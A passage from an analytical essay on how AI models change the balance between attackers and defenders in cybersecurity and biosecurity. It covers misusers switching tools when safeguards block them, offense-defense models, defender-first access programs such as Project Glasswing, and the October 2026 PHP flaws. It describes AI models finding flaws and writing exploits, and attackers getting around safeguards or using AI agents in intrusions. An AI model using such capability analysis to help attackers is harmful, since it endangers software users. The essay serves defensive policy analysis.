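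The value of q depends on what the misuser wants to do, so it can't be read directly from a lag in months. Open-weight models have been able to write a convincing scam email for years, so for that purpose q is close to 1 and a refusal by the newest model prevents little. For a task that only the newest models can do, q may start near zero and then jump when an open-weight model can do it too. GPT-6 Astra, which can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, came out in September 2026. If the usual lag holds, an open-weight model with the same ability would arrive between about March and September 2027.

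During that time, safeguards can work well even against determined attackers. Suppose 90% of blocked attackers switch to a substitute that is 10% as effective as the blocked tool for the first nine months and 90% as effective after that. The safeguards would prevent 91% of the harm in the first nine months and 19% afterward, or about 46% over two years. Commey assumes that well-resourced attackers take about a year on average to find a substitute, which is close to the upper end of Rescorla's range.

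Rescorla is pessimistic about stopping sophisticated misusers, because open-weight models are already powerful enough for many of their purposes, and recommends concentrating on limiting the damage from misuse. This is persuasive for anything that open-weight models already do well, but less so for the newest and most dangerous capabilities. Misusers may have no good substitute for those for months, provided that the safeguards resist jailbreaks and competing developers have similar ones. Rescorla puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at rough parity, so if one had weak safeguards, misusers could switch to its model without waiting for an open-weight one.

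An open-weight model can also be more useful to a criminal than its test scores suggest, because no developer can close the account or pass evidence to the police. A fraud gang might get worse emails from such a model but keep operating longer. Over a year, q could exceed 1 even though the model is less capable.

### The people who gave up

Nobody has good data on misusers who stop after a safeguard blocks them. A developer that closes an account doesn't see what the user does next. Investigators may later find people who switched to another service, but those who gave up leave no further evidence. Known cases therefore tend to make switching look more common than it is. The survey of OxyContin users had a similar weakness, because it recruited people in treatment programs and would have missed anyone who had simply quit.

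The opioid and policing studies partly avoid this problem by counting deaths and crimes, which are recorded whoever is responsible. Researchers can estimate the net effect from these totals without following any individual. This is harder for AI misuse. Victims of fraud rarely know whether the fraudster used a model, let alone which one. Biological attacks are too rare for researchers to learn much from a change in their number.

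Suppose a developer bans 100 people and investigators later find 30 of them misusing other models. The share who switched, s, could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1, depending on what the other 70 did. If the substitutes are half as effective, the ban prevented between 50% and 85% of the harm.

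## What the offense-defense balance is and how it is modeled

The harm misusers cause depends on how well their targets protect themselves, as well as on the tools misusers have. Defenders can use AI too, so one release may strengthen both sides. The offense-defense balance is how much a technology helps attackers compared with defenders. Scholars of war developed the idea in the 1970s to explain when states are tempted to strike first, and writers on cybersecurity and AI have since adopted it.

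### Three meanings that can disagree

The offense-defense balance classically means the relative cost of attack and defense. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, divide the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an invader has to spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defenses, the ratio is 3:1, which favors defense. The term can also mean the probability that an attack succeeds, given what both sides have spent, or the total harm after both sides have invested, including both the cost of the defenses and the damage from attacks.

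These measures can move in different directions. Suppose a new AI model halves the cost of attacking a company's computers, and the company triples its security budget. The extra security lowers the chance that any one attempt succeeds, but the lower cost of attacking attracts more criminals.

| Measure | Before the model | After the model | Side the change favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack spending that offsets $1 of defense | $0.50 | $0.25 | Attack |
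| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 20% | 10% | Defense |
| Successful attacks a year | 2 (of 10) | 3 (of 30) | Attack |
| Losses of $1 million per successful attack, plus the security budget | $2m + $1m = $3m | $3m + $3m = $6m | Attack |

If attempts had risen only to 15, successful attacks would have fallen to 1.5 a year. The company would still be worse off, at $4.5 million, because of its security spending.

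*The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defense has a large advantage. They do worst when attack has an intermediate advantage, because they pay for large armies to deter each other and still fight large wars when deterrence fails. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper.

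A developer deciding whether to release a model needs the third measure, total harm, which depends in part on the cost ratio and the chance of success. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists other meanings of the balance, such as how exposed a country is to coercion, and questions whether it is useful to ask which side the balance favors overall.

The offense-defense balance also depends on who is fighting and what they are fighting over. An essay on the blog The Course Correct describes a hypothetical country that builds walls to keep one neighbor from invading. Another neighbor has contagious biological weapons but has never used them because it fears the disease would spread back across the border. The walls remove that fear, so a defense against invasion makes a biological attack more attractive.

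### Why growth can help attackers first and defenders later

A new model may leave the methods of attack and defense unchanged but let both sides do far more of each. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when both sides' investments grow in proportion. One of their two main cases is the search for unknown software flaws. The attacker wants flaws that the defender has missed. If a system contains N flaws, and the two sides put in enough effort to find A and D of them, the attacker can expect to end up with

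S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

usable flaws. The "min" terms are there because nobody can find more than N. The formula multiplies the number of flaws the attacker finds by the share the defender has missed. For a system with 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, it gives these results:

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
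| 20 | 80% | 16 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 80 | 20% | 16 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more usable flaws. Past the halfway point, the defender already knows most of the flaws the attacker finds. The amount of defense that a unit of attacking effort offsets also rises and then falls. For an attacker who wants one usable flaw, it is 9 units when the defender has found 10 flaws, 25 units at 50 flaws, and 9 units at 90.

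Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. A small defending army leaves gaps where an attacker can concentrate its forces, while a large enough one covers the whole front. France's Maginot Line stopped short of the Belgian border, partly because of cost, and Germany planned its Second World War invasion to take advantage of the gap.

Defenders catch up when full coverage of a weak point stops attacks there and they can cover every weak point, but these conditions don't always hold. Missile defense probably doesn't meet the second condition, because interceptors fired in huge numbers would get in each other's way. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its target, an average of 2 missiles get through when each side fires 10, and 20 get through when each side fires 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for later work.

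The software result assumes that attackers and defenders search for flaws independently. If both used the same AI model and found the same flaws, the attacker would find nothing the defender had missed, and Garfinkel and Dafoe confirm that this overlap favors defense. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, however, raises the possibility that randomness in AI output leads the two sides to different flaws even when they examine the same system. Researchers could test this by running the same tools repeatedly and comparing the flaws they find.

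The formula also assumes that programmers add no new flaws and that a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it, and it takes both sides' effort as given. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that the favorable outcome at high investment depends on companies investing in defense. If attackers adopt better tools and a company doesn't, the company never reaches the part of the curve where growth helps it.

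### When publishing helps defenders more

A developer that publishes its research or a model's parameters gives attackers and defenders the same knowledge. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines which side can do more with it. The paper followed a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared large amounts of fake news and reviews. Critics who wanted an immediate full release borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish the flaws they find after giving the software's maker time to fix them.

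An attacker gains from a publication only if they would not have obtained the knowledge anyway and are able to use it. The attackers who gain most are therefore those skilled enough to apply an idea but not to discover it. The same holds for defenders, but their gain also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to spread.

Software does well on the last two counts. Programmers can often write a patch, a correction to the code, within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates can deliver it to users. Attackers would also have found many of the flaws without help.

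Other fields lack such a remedy. Decades of work on HIV have shown that some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against. In 2003, a researcher explained how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. Plans for a uranium centrifuge help a country build a bomb but don't help its neighbor build better bomb shelters.

Shevlane and Dafoe expected much AI misuse to be hard to patch, like flaws in locks and unlike flaws in software, because it works by imitating people and exploiting ordinary social habits. Criminals had already faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no update can stop employees from trusting a voice they know. Software that detects AI-generated content offers some protection, but attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing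 AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

AI models now find software flaws in addition to imitating people, so they partly affect software security, the field where Shevlane and Dafoe were most optimistic about defense. But a patch protects only those who install it, and *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* cites an average of 471 days for hospital systems to deploy one.

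### Whether the balance changes much at all

The essayist Maxwell Tabarrok argues that the offense-defense balance rarely changes, even during technological revolutions, and that anyone who expects AI to upset it bears the burden of proof. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither died out nor overwhelmed the internet. Sequencing a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without a noticeable change in biological attacks. In Tabarrok's longest data series, which runs from 1400 to 2013, the share of the world's population killed in war varies greatly from year to year but has almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords to airstrikes.

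Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that every attacker is also a defender. Invaders have to hold what they conquer, and hackers have to secure their own computers, so a technology that makes attack easier hurts its users as well as helping them.

A related argument is that defenders adapt. Accurate long-range rifles made it easier to shoot a president, but bodyguards responded with armored cars and bulletproof glass. If $10,000 worth of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, a navy would buy any effective protection that cost less than the carriers it would otherwise lose. A forecast that counts only the lost carriers holds the navy's behavior fixed.

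Both arguments support a claim about damage more than a claim about cost. If bodyguards need increasingly expensive equipment to keep a president equally safe, the cost ratio has moved toward attack and total harm has risen, even though no more presidents die. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, a reply to Tabarrok, uses offense-defense theory to give another reason why death rates are a poor measure of the balance. Strong defenses can make wars longer and deadlier, as in the First World War, so large shifts in both directions could leave the death rate flat. As examples of such shifts, critics mention cannons, which defeated castle walls, and the machine gun, which favored defenders.

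The reply also points out that, throughout history, states have used a temporary advantage to conquer or wipe out others. The balance may have recovered afterward, but only the survivors were there to adapt. Anyone who concludes from today's societies that societies adapt is therefore relying on a sample of survivors. This objection is weaker against the death rates, which include the victims too.

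Other critics accept that adversaries usually adapt to each other, but they expect this only when change is slow enough for adaptation to keep up. Predators and prey can keep pace over many generations, but a sudden advantage for one side can drive the other to local extinction. Defenders had time to adapt as computing costs fell over fifty years, but they may not have as much time to adapt to a new AI capability.

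Averages are also a poor guide to extreme events. According to the reply, no conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people in the world, but several did in each later century. One reader attributed this to wars drawing in more of the world at once, and pointed out that the English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the country's population without much effect on the global rate. That explanation weakens the evidence that weapons have become more destructive, but it doesn't make a worldwide disaster less worrying, since fewer places would escape it.

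Tabarrok's argument is therefore most convincing for harms that recur and that people survive, such as fraud, and much weaker for a disaster that would leave no time to adapt. Biological attacks have been so rare that their steady record is weak evidence of what would happen if many more people could carry one out.

### Newer models and the speed of repair

Work on AI has moved away from the contest between two states. Corsi and colleagues treat society as the party affected by a model's release. Their 2024 framework has six elements: what the model can do, who can use it, how easily people can modify it, how it spreads, what safeguards it has, and the political and social setting. In their example of disinformation, an easily modified model lets propagandists remove its filters but also lets defenders adapt it quickly to detect new tactics. The framework helps assessors notice both effects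 but doesn't measure which is larger.

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) forecasts that attackers will gain more in the short term and that defenders may gain more later. Most tools for finding flaws or testing a network serve either side, but attackers can try again after a failure and can profit from an unreliable tool if it works on a few of many targets. Defenders need reliability, because a missed attack can be ruinous and a false alarm can interrupt business. The paper predicts that defenders will benefit over time from earlier access to new models, AI-written patches, and software with mathematical proofs of its security.

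The study reports that the best models performed poorly on a leading test of finding flaws in code, but this evidence is out of date because it predates models such as GPT-6 Astra. The study's argument about slow repairs doesn't depend on how well models find flaws, though, and may even be stronger if models get better at finding them.

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models repair as a queue. Suppose a security team can fix 100 flaws a month and receives 40 valid reports. If AI makes discovery 2.5 times as fast, the team is at its limit. At four times the original speed, 160 reports arrive each month and the backlog grows by 60 a month. This surge ends when AI has found most of the old flaws. After that, reports arrive only about as fast as programmers create new flaws, so the team needs enough permanent capacity to fix those.

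Faghani also simulated attacks spreading through 260 connected systems, with discovery eight times as fast as normal. In a network with a few highly connected hubs, the final risk score was 0.66 when repair capacity doubled, 0.83 when the links between systems were 60% weaker, and 0.62 with both changes, so most of the reduction came from repair capacity. The simulation probably exaggerates the danger of discovery because it treats a flaw as a risk only once it is in the repair backlog, even though finding a flaw that attackers already know about adds no risk.

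*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, October 2026) models attackers' and defenders' discoveries separately. It assumes that each unpatched flaw attracts a growing number of attackers. The average number of times attackers exploit a flaw stays finite only if the attackers' growth rate is below both the rate at which the defender discovers flaws and the defender's spare patching rate, the capacity left after keeping up with new flaws. The first and last rows below are cases from the paper, and the others follow from its formula.

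| Case | Discovery rate | Spare patching rate | Attacker growth rate | Average exploits per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 34 |
| Discovery twice as fast | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 16 |
| Instant discovery | No delay | 0.20 | 0.15 | 10 |
| Total patching capacity 20% higher | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 9 |
| AI doubles both sides' capabilities | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.55 | No finite average |

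In this example, a 20% increase in patching capacity achieves slightly more than instant discovery. If the attackers' growth rate rose to 0.20, even instant discovery would not keep the average finite unless patching also became faster. In the last row, patching is fast enough, but attackers multiply faster than the defender discovers flaws. Giving both sides the same improvement therefore doesn't preserve the balance between them.

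The average is not finite because a few flaws stay open for so long, and attract so many attackers, that they dominate it. In a second version of the model, attackers gradually lose interest and the average remains finite. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (2026) describes real patching as having bursts of new work, long backlogs and some extremely slow repairs. Cosandal and colleagues assume a steadier process, which would understate how often a flaw stays open for a very long time.

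### What separates cyber from biological risk

Much of the difference comes from how long a fix takes, who pays for it, and whether people can tolerate a single failure.

A software company can often write a patch in weeks, although customers may take more than a year to install it. For a new pathogen, researchers first have to find a treatment or vaccine, which may not exist. Better AI doesn't guarantee that they will find one. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein-prediction model that still can't find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

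Software patches and vaccines also differ in cost. Once a company has written a patch, another copy costs almost nothing, but every vaccinated person needs a dose. Each customer still has to pay to test and install the patch, so cheap copies don't ensure good cybersecurity. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender that chooses its protection first and an attacker that responds. The defender may rationally choose not to buy enough protection to remove the attacker's reason to attack, because that much protection can cost more than the losses it would prevent.

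That decision doesn't account for losses to anyone else. *The Adversarial Discount* suggests that companies spend too much on private protection that diverts attackers to their neighbors, and too little on sharing warnings that would help everyone. This conclusion extends the paper's model and is not derived from it. The gap between private and public benefit is probably wider for pandemics, because one person's infection endangers people who had no say in prevention spending.

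An assessor should look at the share of attacks that succeed if defenders can tolerate some failures, and at the chance of even one success if they can't. A bank can refund a defrauded customer, study the method and improve its filters, and halving the success rate of fraud roughly halves the losses. Suppose instead that ten groups a year try to start a pandemic, each with an independent 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds within ten years is 63% (1 − 0.99^100). Halving each group's chance lowers this only to 39%, and defenders couldn't learn from a successful attack until the pandemic had begun. Some cyberattacks, such as one that disables a power grid for months, may be just as hard to tolerate, and an assessor should treat them more like the pandemic than like fraud.

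## Giving defenders access first: the model and the record of 2026

Repairs take time, so a developer may be able to help defenders through defender-first access, which lets vetted defenders use a new model for a period before general release. They can then find and fix flaws while attackers still have older tools. The idea has a precedent in computer security, where researchers have long delayed publishing the flaws they find.

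### Why a deadline can beat both secrecy and immediate disclosure

A researcher who finds a flaw in someone else's software has to decide when to tell the public. Publishing at once alerts attackers before a patch exists. Keeping the flaw secret forever protects users only until an attacker finds it too, and the software's maker has little reason to fix it quickly, because it pays for the patch while its customers suffer most of the damage.

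Arora, Telang and Xu modeled this choice in 2008, as *The Oracle's Gambit* recounts. In their model, a coordinator sets a deadline for disclosure and the software's maker decides when to release a patch. The best deadline is long enough for the maker to write the patch but short enough that the maker doesn't put it off. The industry settled on 90 days, with a possible 30-day extension.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a flaw causes 1 unit of harm a week while it is secret, because a few attackers have found it on their own, and 10 units a week once it is public. A patch ends the harm immediately. The maker can write one in 8 weeks if it hurries but takes 30 weeks if nobody presses it.

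| Policy | Patch arrives | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | Week 8 | 80 |
| Permanent secrecy | Week 30 | 30 |
| 12-week deadline, and the maker meets it | Week 12 | 12 |
| 12-week deadline, but the maker still takes 30 weeks | Week 30 | 12 + 180 = 192 |

The bottom row is the partial equilibrium assessment of the deadline, since it holds the maker's schedule fixed. An assessor who relied on it would reject the best policy in the table. But the row is an accurate forecast for a maker that can't work any faster, such as a few volunteers with more reports than they can handle.

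According to *The Oracle's Gambit*, delayed disclosure works under three conditions. Attackers must not already know about the flaw, the maker must patch it before attackers find it on their own, and users must install the patch before attackers can work backward from it to an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw). AI makes all three conditions harder to meet because different people's AI agents can find the same flaw cheaply, and the time needed to turn a patch into an exploit has fallen from days or weeks to hours.

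### A race between two sides with the same tools

*The Oracle's Gambit* therefore moves the timing decision from the flaw to the model that finds flaws. An AI developer takes the coordinator's place and chooses a window, the number of weeks defenders have the new model before attackers do. A window of zero is an ordinary public release. The developer can also withhold the model from both sides for all 48 weeks of the game.

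A defender and an attacker then race over one to three flaws. Each takes one action a week, and its chance of success depends on the AI model that side uses. The attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. Users install the patch gradually over about nine weeks, based on an industry average of 63 days. An attacker with a working exploit can use it every week, and the damage is proportional to the share of users who are still unpatched. The attacker can also work out an exploit by comparing the software before and after a patch.

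The paper solves the game backward. It starts with the last week, when neither side has later weeks to plan for, and calculates the best choices in every possible situation. It then uses those results to do the same for the week before, and so on back to the start. This gives the harm each window would lead to if both sides played as well as possible. The developer then compares the windows, counting a penalty against each one for every week it withholds the model from the public.

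An action that succeeds with probability p each week takes 1/p weeks on average, which allows a rough estimate of the race. The paper gives Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic announced in April 2026, a weekly chance of 0.31 of finding a flaw and 0.26 of writing an exploit. An attacker using it needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 weeks. A defender using it must find the flaw, write a patch (0.31 per week), test it (0.37 per week) and ship it, which always takes one week. That takes 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 weeks, so on average the attacker is ready about three weeks before the patch ships.

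If only the defender has Mythos and the attacker has to use the older Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker's chances fall to 0.22 and 0.14. The attacker now needs 11.7 weeks, and the order reverses. The same calculation for the other models in the paper gives these averages:

| Models in use | Attacker ready | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have GPT-4o | 39.3 weeks | 34.7 weeks |
| Both have OpenAI o4-mini | 22.6 weeks | 21.0 weeks |
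| Both have Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 weeks | 15.0 weeks |
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Attacker has Opus 4.6, defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

The paper attributes the attacker's advantage to the defender's extra steps, but the defender always has them. At these rates, the attacker leads only from Opus 4.5 onward, as AI gets better at writing exploits. In the full game, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34.

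Attacks still do some damage when the patch ships first, because most users haven't installed it when the attacker is ready a week and a half later. Keeping the attacker on Opus 4.6 reduces the frequency of attacks to 0.26 and improves the defender's welfare from −13.22 to −9.47, where one unit is a week of attacks when no users have patched.

For a release like that of Mythos, with two flaws at stake, the best window is 24 weeks. Compared with a public release, it saves the defender 3.48 units and lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. Waiting costs the developer 0.05 units a week, or 1.2 in total. Because the developer bears that cost while others receive the savings, a developer that gave more weight to its own losses would choose too short a window, much as a software maker left to itself patches too slowly.

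### How far to trust the 24 weeks

The success rates in the game are estimates that GPT-5.1 made from test results and developers' reports while simulating five experts, such as a malware specialist and a compliance officer. To allow for error, the paper varied the rates at random and solved the one-flaw game again 150 times for each pair of successive models. A head start was the best choice in 80–95% of the runs. But the range of variation was based on how much the five simulated experts disagreed, and five copies of one model may share a mistake that their disagreement doesn't reveal.

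A modest error could also remove the defender's small lead. If an attacker with Opus 4.6 has a 0.18 chance of writing an exploit each week instead of 0.14, which is within the experts' disagreement, the attacker is ready in 10.1 weeks and the defender has no lead. A head start would still reduce the damage, because without one the attacker would be ready in 7.1 weeks.

The length of the window is less certain than the case for having one. The best window is 24 weeks with two flaws but 12 with one. It also depends on the cost of delay, which the paper could not base on public data. The paper tried a range of costs on an invented pair of models and chose a cost that put the best window between the extremes. With the rates estimated for Mythos, some head start was best at every cost examined, but the best length varied.

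In the game, the defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got with each flaw, whereas real defenders lack this information and sometimes spend weeks on a flaw that nobody is attacking. The paper acknowledges that the game therefore overstates the defender's strength, but argues that the head start helps because of the difference in tools, regardless of what the defender can see. Hospital systems that take an average of 471 days to install a patch would fare much worse than the game's users, since the game ends after 336 days.

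Finally, the game assumes that attackers have only the older model until the window closes. Nobody leaks the new one, no attacker poses as a defender to get it, and no rival offers an equivalent. In a week-by-week calculation of the one-flaw race, if the attacker switches from Opus 4.6 to a model as good as Mythos after three weeks, the exploit is ready after 8.0 weeks on average, still before the patch. The patch comes first only if the attacker stays on the older model for at least about 11 weeks.

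An open-weight equivalent of Mythos took longer than that to arrive, but not as long as the recommended window. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026), who writes the newsletter *Interconnects AI*, recounts that he judged the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to have matched Mythos's hacking ability. By the dates given there, GLM-5.3 was released about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos. Attackers who switched to it would have ended defenders' head start slightly before a 24-week window was over.

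### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried a version of this policy in April 2026. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software, but did not release the model to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's May update, reports that Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them of high or critical severity.

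The best-known result came from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws Mythos had found. A scan with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes two versions earlier. *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* (The Next Web) reports that Mozilla said an elite human researcher could have found every flaw it had seen. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, called the flaws "finite" and said defenders could at last find them all.

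Mozilla's experience is good evidence that a capable organization can use a head start to repair its own code. How much harm the repairs prevented depends on how many of the flaws attackers would have found and used. If they would have used 5%, the fixes removed about 14 opportunities for attack, and if half, about 135. We can't tell from the number of fixes which figure is closer to the truth. Anthropic's update also includes one direct report of prevented harm, in which Mythos helped a bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

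Progress has been slower where volunteers maintain the software. Anthropic used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical in severity. They confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were high or critical. Human checking and repair then became the bottleneck, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

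Anthropic publishes running totals. The May figures below come from Openwall (2026), a security site that quoted them at the time, and the later figures come from Anthropic's current dashboard (2026).

| Flaws in open-source software | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

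The number of flaws without a known patch tripled, even though the share of patched flaws doubled. Maintainers received 3,491 new reports in just over five months and fixed 532 flaws, so the backlog grew much as Faghani's model of a repair queue predicts. The dashboard somewhat overstates the problem because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, and some will be false alarms. Anthropic may also miss patches that maintainers release without an announcement.

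In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier objects that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic's refusal to release details forces readers to take its word. Anthropic replies that publishing details before users have installed patches would put them at risk. That is a reasonable ground for delay, and the dashboard now lists details of many flaws whose disclosure period has ended. However, the largest claims, which concern the partners' own software, are still hard for outsiders to check.

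An unpatched flaw on Anthropic's list was already in the software, but it becomes more dangerous when attackers get tools that can find it too. The added risk therefore depends on how many flaws maintainers fixed before a model like GLM-5.3 arrived, and open-source maintainers had fixed only a small minority. Companies that own their code moved much faster. Anthropic reports that customers used its public model Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they didn't need to go through volunteers.

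### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI has its own program for vetted defenders, called Daybreak. In August 2026, it said it was delaying GPT-6 Astra because of the model's hacking abilities. Days later, it gave approved defenders a less restricted version of an existing model (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026). Astra came out in September with safeguards. *The Oracle's Gambit* leaves out safeguards of this kind, so attackers in the game get the model's full abilities as soon as the window closes. Real developers can keep the most dangerous functions restricted for much longer.

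OpenAI took this approach with GPT-6 Cyber, which it introduced on November 5. It trained the model to find flaws and build exploits, and initially offered it only to selected customers in the program's more permissive tier. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox. They also built working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, 588 of them new. The exploits could give someone with ordinary access to a machine complete control of it.

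The Firefox result qualifies Holley's optimism. Seven months after Mozilla fixed 271 flaws, a newer model found 81 more serious ones. Some may be in code that programmers added in the meantime, and the rest were there all along. The supply of flaws may be finite, as Garfinkel and Dafoe assume in their formula, but an attacker with the next model can find flaws that the last one missed, so defenders need early access to each new model.

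OpenAI's tests also suggest how quickly models are getting better at exploiting flaws. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had built 166 Linux exploits with the same research tools in July, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian report *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026). OpenAI sent the Linux developers 304 critical findings, along with proposed fixes.

A working exploit helps defenders as well as attackers, because it shows which flaws to fix first. GPT-6 Cyber found that 30 known problems in Firefox were more serious than Mozilla's engineers had thought. For a team with a long backlog, knowing this may be more useful than 30 new reports. But all these figures describe what the model can do for approved researchers. They don't measure how many attacks the resulting patches will prevent, or how many the model would enable if someone stole it or misused an approved account.

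### October 2026

In October, software makers announced so many serious flaws that some people called the month "Black October". The most alarming were in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. Two flaws, which the press called PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run code on a server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) recounts their history, which tests all three conditions for delayed disclosure.

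A PHP developer noticed signs of the first flaw in 2024, after an outside audit. Nobody could show how to exploit it, every proposed fix had drawbacks, and the small security team could not agree on one. Work stalled repeatedly for months. The Foundation had PHP scanned with Claude Mythos in 2026, but the flaw became its top priority only on August 11, when the security firm Calif, working in an OpenAI program to help open-source projects, reported an attack that exploited it. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. The security company Wiz sent further attack methods two weeks later.

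Three teams found the same problem within two weeks, so attackers with similar tools could plausibly have found it too. Such overlap between the two sides' discoveries favors the defender in Garfinkel and Dafoe's search model. But a defender benefits from the overlap only after patching, and until then the problem is unlikely to stay secret.

The patches came on October 21, ten weeks after the August reports, though the Foundation's staff had worked through weekends and eventually around the clock. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, a defender using Mythos takes about seven weeks from discovery to shipping. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Information about the flaws began circulating publicly only on October 20, so someone had already found them independently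 or learned of them privately.

The leak then spoiled the planned release. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) recounts that the Foundation blamed Calif for a video of the exploit and the security company Chainguard for publishing fixes six hours early. Silcock, a programmer, argues that people now point AI agents at the code as soon as a project announces a security patch, so an exploit may exist before most users can install the fix. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release.

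Another PHP flaw became public two days after the patches, before anyone had fixed it. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* that PHP was still preparing the update on November 19, nearly four weeks later. During that time, users of the affected feature were in the worst position in the disclosure table, with a flaw that was public and unpatched.

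Other flaws that month were also old. GitLab, a service for managing code, fixed one that was 12 years old, according to The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026). Fixing such a flaw removes an opportunity that attackers had for over a decade. A surge of disclosures can therefore mean that defenders are clearing a backlog of old flaws, that attackers will soon succeed more often than usual, or both.

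Counting disclosures can't distinguish these possibilities, and the available evidence on attacks is thin. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes criminals who used AI agents, with a person approving their actions, against an estimated 62 organizations. This shows that attackers use such tools for real break-ins, but not how many of the 62 they would have attacked without them. To estimate the net harm of the year's releases, an assessor would need figures for successful attacks and the burden of defense, including the websites that went offline, and an estimate of what both would have been without the new models.

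### Who should get access

Lambert had written a few weeks before the October disclosures that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April, with more incidents as existing trends accelerated. Lambert's evidence was that little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3 came out. By October 30, Lambert still largely held this view but was "nervous about it". Lambert also no longer thought "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent change in how people maintain software.

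Lambert remains somewhat optimistic, partly because finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from any Firefox user who visited it, but a criminal would still have to attract victims to the page. That is a real obstacle, though phishing gangs overcome it every day. A month without known attacks is also weak evidence of safety, since attackers need time to adopt a tool and victims may take months to notice a break-in.

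The security researcher Joshua Saxe makes a stronger case for wide access in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026). He argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and can check software before releasing it. He also argues that defenders have more to gain from AI. They are losing and have every reason to adopt it quickly, while it adds little for skilled teams of attackers, who can already get into almost any organization with traditional methods. AI has been able to write convincing scam messages for years, but attackers have not transformed their operations with it.

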